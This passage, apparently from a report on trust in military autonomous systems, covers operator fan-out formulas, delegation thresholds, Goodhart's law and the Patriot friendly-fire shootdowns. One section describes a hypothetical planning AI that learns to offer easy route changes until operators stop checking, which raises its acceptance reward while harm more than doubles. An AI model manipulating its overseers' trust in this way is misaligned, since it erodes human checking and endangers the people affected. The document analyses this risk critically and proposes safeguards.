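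Writing the case shows that a 95% chance of stopping for a person is not acceptable on a track that soldiers use. A composite score could have hidden this problem, because the average of 92%, 95% and 85% looks respectable. The remedy is a rule about where people may walk, which is now part of the claim. If the forward platoon can't follow that rule, the claim fails even though no test result has changed.

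The commander's case also won't suit everyone. The soldiers at the forward position care little about the arrival rate but a great deal about the dummy casualty, and they need to know about the rule. The sergeant needs to know that the claim doesn't cover the wet nights when he has had to use the vehicle.

An assurance case can still be wrong. Its writers usually want approval, so they may look for evidence that supports the claim and overlook the rest. Razin and Alexander note that evidence can't cover every situation a complex system will meet, so a case also relies on arguments that the remaining risks are manageable. Wishful thinking is easiest to hide in those arguments. The brigade should give the case to someone who gains nothing from approval, such as an engineer from another unit, and ask for the most likely way the vehicle could kill someone even if every line in the table were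 true.

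## Using trust measurements to size forces and plan missions

The brigade's assurance case covers one kind of run by one vehicle. A planner with sixty vehicles also has to decide how many operators to assign and which deliveries to leave to the vehicles. Trust affects both decisions, because an operator who doubts a vehicle watches it more closely and can therefore supervise fewer. The figures for the supply vehicles are again invented.

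### How many vehicles one operator can supervise

Fan-out is the number of vehicles that one operator can supervise effectively. The usual formula comes from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. One robot takes up interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time) of the operator's day, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

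fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a supply vehicle drives for 12 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes 3 minutes. Each vehicle then needs an operator's attention for 3 minutes in every 15, so one operator can supervise 12/3 + 1 = 5 vehicles, a number called the operator's fan-out. A second operator distrusts the vehicle, so he checks it after 8 minutes. He spends 4 minutes on it because he goes over the whole route before letting it continue. His fan-out is 8/4 + 1 = 3. Supervising 60 vehicles takes 12 operators like the first or 20 like the second, which means 36 or 60 people to cover three shifts a day.

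Olsen and Goodrich noticed that users who don't trust a robot intervene much sooner, so neglect time in real use depends partly on the user. Olsen and Wood found the same effect in *Fan-out*, when they tested the fan-out formula on simulated robots. They first measured neglect time without users, by placing a robot at random, giving it a random goal and timing it until it reached the goal or stopped making progress. These times were much longer than users allowed in practice. Videotapes showed that users redirected robots before they got stuck, and gave them short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robots with harder ones. Olsen and Wood switched to measuring activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command.

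Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, divide neglect time into how long the robot can operate by itself and how long a person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the two times grows. The paper reports that the two most common older formulas both overestimated fan-out in the study that tested this model.

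Over-trust doesn't raise the limit either. Suppose a third operator leaves each vehicle alone for 20 minutes, although it gets stuck after 12. The formula gives him 20/3 + 1, or nearly 8 vehicles. But each one stands still for 8 minutes in every 23, so on average only five are working. A commander who ranked operators by the number of vehicles assigned to them would put him first in the unit.

Planners can compare how long operators leave a vehicle alone with how long it can safely run. If operators check after 8 minutes and the logs show the vehicle drives well for 12, better training or a clearer display could free up to eight of the 20 operators. If the vehicle gets stuck after 8 minutes on mud, the operators' distrust is justified, and the unit needs at least 20 operators on muddy nights.

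### Vehicles that wait for attention

The basic formula assumes that help arrives as soon as a vehicle needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a vehicle spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs attention. To measure both kinds of wait, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Participants used one of four displays, ranging from a table of times to software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Participants who missed a problem took an average of 264 seconds to notice it, while a typical wait for a busy operator lasted 35 seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for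 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

Including these waits cut the predicted fan-out in the harder session by 36% for the most automated display and by up to 67% for the others. One display highlighted busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule, and its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the results suggest that more help from software can leave an operator with less attention for the vehicles.

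If the trusting operator's vehicles wait an average of 3 minutes each time, his fan-out falls from 5 to 12/(3 + 3) + 1 = 3. The unit again needs 20 operators. An alarm that sounds when a vehicle stops might reduce that number, but a campaign to increase trust wouldn't.

Fan-out is also a maximum. An operator with five vehicles that each take up 20% of his time has no time left over. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay within that limit, the trusting operator should have three vehicles and the distrustful one two, so the unit would need 20 trusting operators instead of 12, or 30 distrustful ones instead of 20. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also found evidence from simulated operators that people may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

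More vehicles also make each interaction longer. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two steps take longer with ten vehicles than with three, so a planner can't safely apply an interaction time measured with three vehicles to a team of ten.

### Ratios from recent exercises

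Companies and armed forces report ratios well above these. Swarm Aero (2026), which makes software for controlling drones, says that one operator commanded a mix of aircraft and boats at a US Navy experiment in Florida, using a single interface for seven platforms. Its chief executive speaks of dozens of platforms. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and the evidence is limited. The company reports three hits on three live-fire targets, which would show only that reliability is at least 46%, at 90% confidence. It doesn't report how long each platform ran unattended.

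Other reported numbers are swarm sizes, which are not the same as workloads. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*, describes a demonstration with ten quadcopters. Dstl reports that the British Army spent eight weeks experimenting with a test bed of eight aircraft. Soldiers command such a swarm as a group, whereas the fan-out formula assumes that each vehicle needs separate attention. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, extended his model to group commands and found that they let one person control more machines but see and direct each one less well. This may suit ten drones searching a forest, but it suits ten supply vehicles less well if each goes to a different platoon and may meet different people on the track.

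Some experienced units use several people per drone, rather than several drones per person. At the Aurora 26 exercise in Sweden in May 2026, Ukrainian soldiers who had just come from the front caused NATO forces serious trouble with small drones. Kyiv Independent's *Meet Ukrainian drone team that demolished NATO forces in war game* says that six were in the field at a time, in one reconnaissance team and one strike team. If each team flew one drone at a time, that is three people per drone. A pilot who steers a drone by hand can't neglect it at all, so the formula gives him a fan-out of about 1, and it doesn't count the rest of his team.

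The Pentagon hopes each person will be able to control far more vehicles. Sputnik's *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), a Russian state agency's account of a Pentagon statement, describes the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme. It began in January 2026 and aims to let one operator command a mixed fleet in several domains, such as air and sea. The Pentagon will announce results when the programme ends. Until then, single-operator control is a design goal and doesn't justify cutting posts.

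### Deciding which tasks to delegate

A planner should delegate a task to an autonomous system when the expected loss with the system is lower than without it. Suppose a failed delivery counts as a loss of 10 units. A crewed truck succeeds 95% of the time, and the risk to its crew from the enemy adds a loss of 0.7 units per run, so its expected loss is 0.05 × 10 + 0.7 = 1.2. If an autonomous vehicle succeeds with probability p, its expected loss is 10(1 − p), which is lower than 1.2 only when p is above 88%.

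In general, let L be the cost of a failed delivery, q the truck's chance of success and e the cost of exposing the crew. The planner should delegate when:

p > q − e/L

The threshold moves a good deal from night to night:

| Situation | Cost of failure (L) | Truck succeeds (q) | Cost of exposure (e) | Vehicle must succeed more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 10 | 95% | 0.7 | 88% |
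| Quiet road | 10 | 95% | 0.1 | 94% |
| Enemy drones over the road | 10 | 85% | 3 | 55% |
| Platoon about to run out of ammunition | 50 | 95% | 0.7 | 94% |

In the last row, a more important cargo raises the threshold when a truck is available, because the danger to the crew matters less compared with the consequences of failure. The sergeant's urgent need made him call for a vehicle he distrusted, but he had no truck to send.

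These thresholds differ from the earlier 79% because, in that example, losing the vehicle counted for 4 points and the danger to the driver had more weight. If every failure on an ordinary night also meant losing a vehicle worth 4 units, the threshold would rise from 88% to 91%. Planners should therefore agree on the values assigned to losses before they see test results, or they may choose values that favour the machine they want.

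The success rate must also account for the operator. A vehicle that would arrive on 92% of runs with a careful operator may arrive on only 85% with one who approves every bad detour. On an ordinary night, the planner should delegate to the vehicle with the careful operator, but send a truck instead of the other pair. The planner can use reliance rates from the logs to account for the operator, whereas a questionnaire score has no obvious place in the formula.

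### When the success rate is uncertain

The earlier test had 18 arrivals in 20 night runs. The observed 90% is above the 88% threshold, but the lower bound of about 75% is below it. A planner deciding on a single run should use his best estimate of p, because the expected loss depends on the average of the possible success rates, not their spread. If he considered every rate equally likely before the test, his estimate is now 19/22, or 86%. That is just under the threshold, so he should send the truck.

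The uncertainty matters when he has many runs to plan, because he can learn from the early ones. Suppose he thinks the vehicle's true success rate is equally likely to be 95% or 78%. The expected loss is then 1.35 units per run for the vehicle and 1.2 for the truck. With 100 deliveries ahead, he could send the vehicle on the first ten and keep using it only if at least nine arrive. He would keep a 95% vehicle 91% of the time and a 78% vehicle 32% of the time. On average, the ten trial runs would lose about 1.5 units more than truck runs, but the better choices afterwards would save about 14, so the trial is worthwhile. He should use it to deliver water and batteries rather than a platoon's last ammunition.

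A reserve truck changes the calculation more than extra testing does. Suppose a truck goes out whenever the vehicle fails, and the delay counts as a loss of 2 units. With another 1.2 units for sending the truck, the total loss from a failure is 3.2 units instead of 10, so the vehicle needs to succeed only 63% of the time. A crew has to stay awake for this, but one crew can cover several vehicles if they don't all fail at once.

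Autonomous vehicles may well fail together if the enemy jams them. Suppose ten vehicles go out each night, each with a 10% chance of failure, and the unit has two reserve trucks. If the failures are independent, more than two vehicles will fail on about 7% of nights, and on most of those nights only one delivery will be left without a truck. If the failures come from jamming that stops all ten vehicles on one night in ten, eight deliveries will be left without a truck on those nights. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, so a planner who knows only that rate can't tell them apart.

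### When the radio link fails

Suppose the vehicle arrives on 94% of runs with a working link and on 80% when the link is down for the whole run. If x is the chance of losing the link, the overall arrival rate is (94 − 14x)%, which stays above 88% only if x is below 43%. The planner can therefore delegate on a night when the expected chance of jamming is 25%. If it is 60%, he can delegate only if he has a reserve truck or the road is too dangerous for drivers.

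Lost links also reduce fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich compare communication delays to neglect, because in both cases the robot has to manage without its user. If five vehicles stop during an outage and each needs 3 minutes of help when the link returns, the last one waits another 12 minutes. A unit that plans for jamming therefore needs either more operators than the daytime ratio suggests or vehicles that can continue safely without them. A runtime monitor that stops a vehicle at the lane's edge keeps people safer, but each stop adds to the queue.

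*AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026), an August report from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, advises American forces to presume that most future operations will take place where connections are poor or absent. Jamming, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons could cause this. For the supply vehicle, that means planning with the 80% rate. The planner would keep the truck on ordinary nights but still send the vehicle when drones are watching the road, because the threshold is then 55%.

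Daniels distinguishes acquiring AI for such conditions from building soldiers' trust in it and their ability to use it responsibly. He writes that the technology is advancing faster than the authorities, testing and training that this trust requires. His proposals include settling who has authority over a system throughout its life, testing AI in battlefield conditions that its training did not cover, and passing soldiers' experience to industry faster. The report also draws lessons from how John Deere and Tesla earned users' trust in autonomous machines.

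The advice about testing is sound, but the comparison with tractors and cars is limited because their makers can collect data from customers over ordinary networks and rarely face an enemy who studies the product to defeat it. Daniels also wants education to replace "reflexive doubt" with earned confidence. That is the right aim only if the systems soldiers doubt do work, and the robotic vehicle crews at Fort Carson show how hard it can be to tell whether they do. Four companies, including the defence contractor Leidos, supported the report, although the council says it kept control of the content.

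### Planners that estimate an operator's trust

A human planner can review trust data once a month, while software could estimate each operator's trust during a mission and divide the work accordingly. A common approach is to treat trust as a hidden state and infer it from behaviour.

Suppose the planning software classes an operator as either trusting, accepting 90% of sound route changes, or wary, accepting 60%. At the start of a shift, it assigns the two equal probability. The operator then rejects two sound changes in a row. A trusting operator would do this 0.1² = 1% of the time and a wary one 0.4² = 16% of the time, so the probability that he is trusting falls to 1/17, or 6%. The software now plans for him to supervise three vehicles instead of five. If there are eight vehicles and a trusting colleague is on the same shift, it assigns three to him and five to her. An even split would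 give him one more vehicle than he could adequately supervise, while she had time to spare.

The inference depends on knowing that the changes were sound. If they were bad, he was right to reject them, and the software would have penalised good judgement by treating it as distrust. During a mission, nobody may know for hours which changes were bad.

*Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation (2024)* tested whether such estimates improve task allocation. The researchers compared their trust model with five existing ones and with a planner that ignored trust, using teams of two, five and ten people with equal numbers of robots. Their model raised the task success rate and reduced both errors and average completion time. These results measure performance, so they don't establish that the trust estimates were accurate or that people came to trust the robots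 to the right degree. The study also doesn't show how the method would work when one person has five robots.

The more serious danger is that software which can predict trust can also change it. Suppose a planner earns a reward for every route change that operators accept. It could learn to offer easy, obviously sound changes at first, until operators stopped checking. Take 100 later proposals, of which 80 are sound and 20 bad, and suppose that accepting a bad one does 10 units of harm and rejecting a sound one does 1:

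| | Before the easy proposals | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Sound changes accepted | 90% | 98% |
| Bad changes accepted | 20% | 60% |
| All changes accepted | 76% | 90% |
| Total harm | 48 | 122 |

The planner's reward rises while the harm more than doubles. This can happen without any engineer intending it, because an algorithm that tries many sequences will keep whichever one gets the most acceptances. Engineers should therefore reward the planner for reducing harm, including harm from changes that operators wrongly accept, and never for trust itself. They can also limit what it may adjust. For example, they can let it respect a wary operator's judgement by giving him fewer vehicles, but stop it from choosing what he sees in order to make him less wary. Operators should also know that the software is estimating their trust, since those who find out later may stop trusting both the planner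 and the vehicle.

### Studying trust in simulated missions

Researchers can look for such effects in simulation before a planner reaches a unit. Mansfield, Caamaño and colleagues (2022), in *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems*, describe a wargame designed partly at NATO's maritime research centre in Italy. The players' side uses autonomous systems, including underwater vehicles, to survey a harbour after reports of suspicious behaviour by a terrorist group. Keeping the harbour closed harms the economy and disrupts a peacekeeping operation. The game runs as follows:

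1. A survey records how far each player already trusts autonomous systems.
2. Players go through the mission with current technology, see the survey results and decide whether they trust them enough to reopen the harbour.
3. Teams review more than 60 cards describing possible future technologies, choose three and repeat the mission with them.
4. They make a new choice of technologies and play a final round.

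The game uses reliance as a proxy for trust, so its designers try to control perceived risk and the player's self-confidence, which also affect reliance. They also require that players have something to lose. The harbour decision meets this requirement better than a general question about trust, and it resembles a real planning decision. But players practise the same scenario three times, so they may reopen the harbour in the last round because they understand the scenario better rather than because they trust a new technology. A group that repeated the mission without new technologies would help separate the two effects.

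Mansfield and colleagues also mention that the organizers could even out trust between teams after the first round by showing a trusting team poor results from the autonomous systems and a sceptical team very successful ones. This could make a tidier experiment, but it would be dangerous in training because soldiers would carry trust based on staged results into a real mission. A training simulator should fail about as often as the real vehicle does in the same conditions, or its users should be told that it doesn't.

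### Fit instead of reliability

The delegation formula needs a success rate, which nobody can supply for some uses of AI. Pfaff (2026), a retired colonel who directs research at the US Army War College, discusses AI that helps commanders plan and predict what an enemy will do. In *From Reliability to Fit*, he argues that military command should pay less attention to whether a model is reliable and more to whether people and machines together suit their environment. He accepts reliability as a standard for software that recognizes vehicles, because people can check whether it identified a vehicle correctly.

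A plan's outcome doesn't reliably show whether the plan was sound. A plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed even if it rested on a meaningless correlation. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which don't. More data can solve a puzzle, such as where the enemy's guns are. An enemy commander's intention is closer to a mystery, and a model's past accuracy is little help in deciding whether to believe its next guess.

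Second, he cites John Zerilli and colleagues to argue that AI may be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention and lose their skills. Arithmetic supports part of this. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time and alert officers catch nine errors in ten, so 2% of its outputs are undetected errors. If a better model is wrong only 5% of the time but nobody checks it any more, undetected errors rise to 5%. A model that is wrong 1% of the time is safer than either, even if nobody checks it. Whether better reliability helps or harms therefore depends on how much it reduces checking, and a test team can measure both reliability and checking.

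Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), a longer monograph, proposes metrics for three kinds of fit:

- Representational fit concerns whether the system presents the relevant facts clearly, shows its uncertainty and highlights unusual patterns.
- Inferential fit concerns whether it helps people form explanations that are plausible, consistent with what they know and useful for deciding what to do.
- Output and adaptive fit concerns whether the resulting decisions are good and whether the whole group improves as it learns what happened.

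Staff would score these measures in every decision cycle and track changes in the scores. For one measure, they would compare the value of an explanation with the commander's threshold for action, much as the supply planner compares 86% with 88%. Pfaff concedes that this threshold is subjective and that nobody can fully judge a decision before carrying it out.

Some of the proposed measures have the same weaknesses as other scores. For detecting anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are real) with recall (the share of real cases that the system finds). Suppose there are 50 anomalies. One model raises 50 alerts and finds 30 anomalies, so its precision and recall are both 60%. Another raises 100 alerts and finds 45, so its precision is 45% and its recall is 90%. Both have an F1 score of 60%, but the first misses 20 anomalies and the second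 misses five. A commander who fears an ambush would want the second model, while a staff already swamped with alerts might prefer the first.

Pfaff's case is persuasive for planning aids but much weaker for machines with visible results, such as supply vehicles, because everyone knows by morning whether the ammunition arrived. His point about the whole group still applies to the supply unit, where the vehicle, operator, reserve crew and platoon can each do well separately and still fail together. For example, a reliable vehicle is of little use if its operator is supervising too many others to notice that it has stopped.

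### Whether trust metrics shape real units

There is little evidence that armed forces use trust metrics to decide the size or structure of real units. Most of the fan-out studies used simulations with few participants, and most of the ratios from exercises come without trust measurements. The table-top exercise with the robots projected for 2030 and 2040 explored soldiers' opinions of such weapons, but it didn't test how many operators a platoon would need.

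AI appears to have changed the size of at least one military team. Pfaff cites a 2024 Georgetown University report on the XVIII Airborne Corps, whose fire support element used AI to do with 20 people what had taken significantly more during the Iraq war. This doesn't show that anyone chose the team's size by measuring its trust in the AI. Faster software and better data could explain the reduction, however much the soldiers trusted the system.

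Constraints other than trust may matter more at present. Halldale's *US Army Drone Supply Outpaces Its Trained Operators* reports that the Army is shifting its focus to training as small attack drones reach more squads. A unit with too few trained people can't choose between 12 and 20 operators, however well it measures trust. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, uses autonomous drones to examine eight bottlenecks in adopting military AI, and predicts that trust will ultimately determine the scale at which the military uses it. This forecast is plausible, but it doesn't give planners a ratio to work with.

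A field trial could test whether trust measurements help predict how many vehicles an operator can supervise. Several platoons could supervise three vehicles per operator for one month and five for another, in random order. The testers would record trust by questionnaire, along with deliveries, unnoticed stops and the time each vehicle ran unattended. If the trust measured in the first week predicted which operators could handle five vehicles, the Army would have a reason to use it in staffing. If it didn't, logs of how long operators left the vehicles alone would probably be a better guide than the questionnaire.

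## How a measurement stops tracking trust, and how to notice

A questionnaire that predicts this year how many vehicles an operator can supervise may not predict it next year. Proxy drift occurs when the link between a proxy metric and the property it stands for weakens over time. Units often miss it because they still get a number every month, and the number may even improve. As before, all figures for the supply vehicle are invented.

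### Why proxies fail

Some proxies were never valid. The Army's draft survey for armed robots may be one of these, even though experienced soldiers helped write it. Others work until the conditions, the software, the crews or the enemy's tactics change. People can also learn to improve a number without improving what it is meant to measure, and an enemy can exploit whatever the testers chose to test.

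| Cause | Example with the supply vehicle | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy was never valid | Operators rate the vehicle highly because they like the man who trained them | Ratings stay the same when testers install worse software |
| Something changed | New operators replace the six who took part in the trial | Scores stop predicting results soon after a known date |
| People pursued the number | A captain praises operators who rarely intervene | Interventions fall but nothing else improves |
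| An enemy exploited the test | Enemy soldiers leave a dummy on the track because the vehicle always stops for one | Failures are common only where the enemy is active |

An enemy can exploit behaviour that scores well in tests. The vehicle stopped for a dummy casualty 45 times out of 45 in its acceptance tests. An enemy who learns this can put a dummy on the track and shell the vehicle when it stops. The stopping rate is still a fair measure of how safe people are near the vehicle, but the arrival rate from the tests no longer predicts whether the ammunition will get through.

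The remedy depends on why the measurement stopped tracking trust. If the enemy has learned to stop the vehicle, a better questionnaire won't help. Nor will retraining operators while their captain rewards them for low numbers.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once it becomes a target. It comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The law doesn't explain all proxy drift, since a change of season can make a proxy less reliable even if nobody was targeting it.

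Regressional Goodhart arises when somebody picks the highest scorer on an imperfect measure. Manheim and Garrabrant model a score as the true property plus random noise, so a very high score probably owes something to luck. If the score and the property have a correlation of r, and both follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, the best estimate of the property is:

expected property = r × score

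Suppose an army tests a group of prototype vehicles, and the test score has a correlation of 0.5 with reliability in combat. A prototype that scores two standard deviations above average on the test is expected to be only 0.5 × 2 = 1 standard deviation above average in combat reliability. Its actual reliability could be higher or lower, and there is about a one-in-eight chance that it is less reliable than the average prototype.

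According to Manheim and Garrabrant, only an exact measure avoids this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, calls it the easiest variant to beat, because a tester who knows the correlation can discount the score. These claims are compatible because discounting corrects the army's forecast but doesn't improve the winning prototype. The army can learn more by retesting the top few prototypes and ignoring their first scores.

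Discounting also assumes that huge errors are very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the effect is weak when errors follow a normal distribution. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the property, the score and the property can be negatively correlated among the top scorers. Suppose a brigade ranks 100 vehicles by the distance they cover between interventions. Most cover 20 to 60 kilometres, but three appear to cover more than 500 because their takeover switches no longer send a signal to the log. A commander who picks the top three for a dangerous mission gets the three with broken switches. If those vehicles have also been poorly maintained, he would have done better to choose at random.

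Extremal Goodhart occurs when pursuing a high score takes a system outside the range where testers observed the link between the score and what it is meant to measure. Suppose that in trials at 10 to 20 km/h, faster vehicles arrived more often because they spent less time under enemy drones. The program therefore doubles the top speed to 40 km/h. With a half-second reaction time and moderate braking, the vehicle needs about 8 metres to stop at 20 km/h and about 26 metres at 40 km/h. Its night camera detects a person at 15 metres, so at the new top speed it can't stop in time. *Embedded Agency* compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolation and describes it as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour can change sharply.

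In causal Goodhart, the person in charge acts on the proxy and so breaks its link with the property it is meant to measure. Operators who trust the supply vehicle tend to intervene less, so a low intervention count is some evidence of trust. If the company commander orders them to intervene only when a crash is imminent, the count might fall from 2.4 an hour to 0.8. His order would have caused the fall, and we could infer little about trust from the new count even if everyone obeyed in good faith.

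Adversarial Goodhart involves people with goals of their own. A contractor who earns a bonus for each completed run could split the six-kilometre trip into two three-kilometre legs, doubling his runs without delivering any more ammunition. An enemy can do similar damage without any incentive from the brigade, as with the dummy on the track.

### Body counts, readiness rates and budgets

*Goodhart's Law* (Stumborg, Blasius et al., Center for Naval Analyses, 2022) gives three examples from defence: body counts in Vietnam, readiness rates for modern fighter aircraft, and the "use it or lose it" rule in Pentagon budgets. Under that rule, a program office that saves money can expect a smaller budget the next year, so managers have a reason to spend whatever is left.

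CNA explains why such cases are common by distinguishing measures of effectiveness from measures of performance. A measure of effectiveness captures the result a force wants, such as control of a province. It is hard to manipulate, but also hard to measure and sometimes impossible to define. A measure of performance, such as the number of enemy dead, is easier to collect and to manipulate. Analysts often settle for measures of performance because they correlate with the desired result, but that correlation may not hold once someone's career depends on the measure.

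Readiness rates matter for autonomous systems too, because availability is part of trustworthiness. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, describes Army targets such as a 90% readiness rate and a 30-day limit on how long any item may be out of action. Suppose a platoon has two supply vehicles and only one working gearbox. The platoon can stay within the limit indefinitely by moving the gearbox from one vehicle to the other every 29 days. It still has only one working vehicle, and the swaps take up its mechanics' time.

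CNA also tells the story of colonial officials in India who offered a bounty on cobra skins, which led people to breed cobras. Manheim and Garrabrant call the same story "supposed", so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. The Patriot missile system is probably the best-documented military case of misleading trust measures.

### Patriot before 2003

Patriot has two firing modes: semi-automatic, in which it fires only when an operator authorizes it, and automatic, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told units in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

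In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles came too fast for people to manage every step of an interception, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. Patriot seemed to do well, although critics later disputed how many Scuds it had stopped. There were anecdotal reports that batteries had nearly fired on friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes that self-congratulation turned into complacency and then into unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. He says he warned against this in a 1992 paper and the Army ignored him. A senior technical specialist on the later inquiry told him the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

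The tests before 2003 left out many features of real air traffic, as Razin and Alexander noted, but they still revealed the central fault. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that in a series of operational tests, Patriot sometimes misclassified what its radar was tracking. Developers didn't fully correct this in later software, and the information didn't reach training courses. Everyone assumed that operators would catch the errors, without testing whether they could.

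Training made it less likely that they would. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to keep track of other aircraft. The Army also cut training time and put less experienced people in the crews. Trainers relied on rote drills, and Hawley says success in these drills became the working measure of whether a crew was ready. This is a case of causal Goodhart. Skilled crews probably do well in drills, so drill scores can be a reasonable sign of skill, but coaching crews for the drills raises their scores without improving their judgement.

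### The shootdowns of the Tornado and the F/A-18

Just before midnight on 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the battery's display showed the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, got no reply, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

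Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The British inquiry says about a minute, and that Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds. An operator might have questioned the display if given a minute, but could do little more than accept it or not in ten seconds. Razin and Alexander's view that the operators had time to stop the engagement therefore depends partly on which figure is right.

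After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted an extra check before Patriot fired, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, but the interceptor found a US Navy F/A-18 with its seeker and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

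The standby rule was a sensible response to the loss of the Tornado, but it changed the meaning of an ordinary order. Someone testing role clarity could have asked the director what would happen when a launcher became ready. The answer might have exposed the confusion, which nobody could have found in Patriot's interception record.

Investigators disagreed about blame. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a military inquiry found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though its published summary gave no details. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair and argues that both crews did what their training and commanders had encouraged. Both views could be partly right, since soldiers can break a written procedure while doing what their unit rewards.

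### What Patriot's proxies missed

On its assigned task, Patriot's record was excellent. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged that eight of the nine interceptions of ballistic missiles had succeeded and that the ninth probably had. It called missile defence in the war a "substantial success". But, as noted earlier, this record was no evidence that Patriot would spare friendly aircraft. Other proxies had similar gaps:

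| Proxy | What it measured | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles intercepted | Whether Patriot could hit missiles | Whether it would spare aircraft |
| Drills completed | Speed and procedure in familiar situations | Judgement about an unusual track |
| A person at the controls | That someone was present | Whether that person could notice and stop an error |
| Users' answers in tests | Opinions of the system | Faults that the users had never met |

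American policy required "positive human control" of such systems. Hawley says that nobody defined this clearly, and that in practice it could mean little more than having someone present at the console. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

So many friendly aircraft were flying that even rare errors were dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the period when Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If Patriot had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in every 10,000 sorties, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the missiles it reported would have been friendly aircraft. An operator who had seen only missiles in training would have no sense of how often a reported missile could be a friendly aircraft.

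Counting friendly aircraft shot down in tests wouldn't have helped much. Patriot shot down two in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,500. If every test flight carried that risk, 500 flights would have had only a 2% chance of producing a shootdown. Misclassified tracks were a better warning because a system must misidentify an aircraft before shooting it down by mistake, and it can misidentify many without firing. Testers had this evidence, so the failure was mainly in how the Army responded to it.

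Other causes had little to do with trust. The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and that a reply from it would have prevented the engagement. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification mode, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its software used broad criteria based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide, though it could have used tighter ones based on Iraq's known missiles. The inquiry also criticized the planning of flight routes and the instructions to aircrew. The minister responsible, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

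Either better calibrated trust or a working power supply might therefore have saved the Tornado. The Defense Science Board noted that the main identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. As with the misclassified tracks, people had a valid warning and didn't act on it.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says that getting approval was often impractical against ballistic missiles because there was too little time, and that the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

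The Army later changed its software and training, and Hawley's team took part in an operational test of a new version in 2006. The test unit completed its training events but did not reach the expected level of performance. Simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that cause them, were still frequent. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Like the earlier drills, a count of completed training events would not have revealed this problem.

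### Should policy set numbers?

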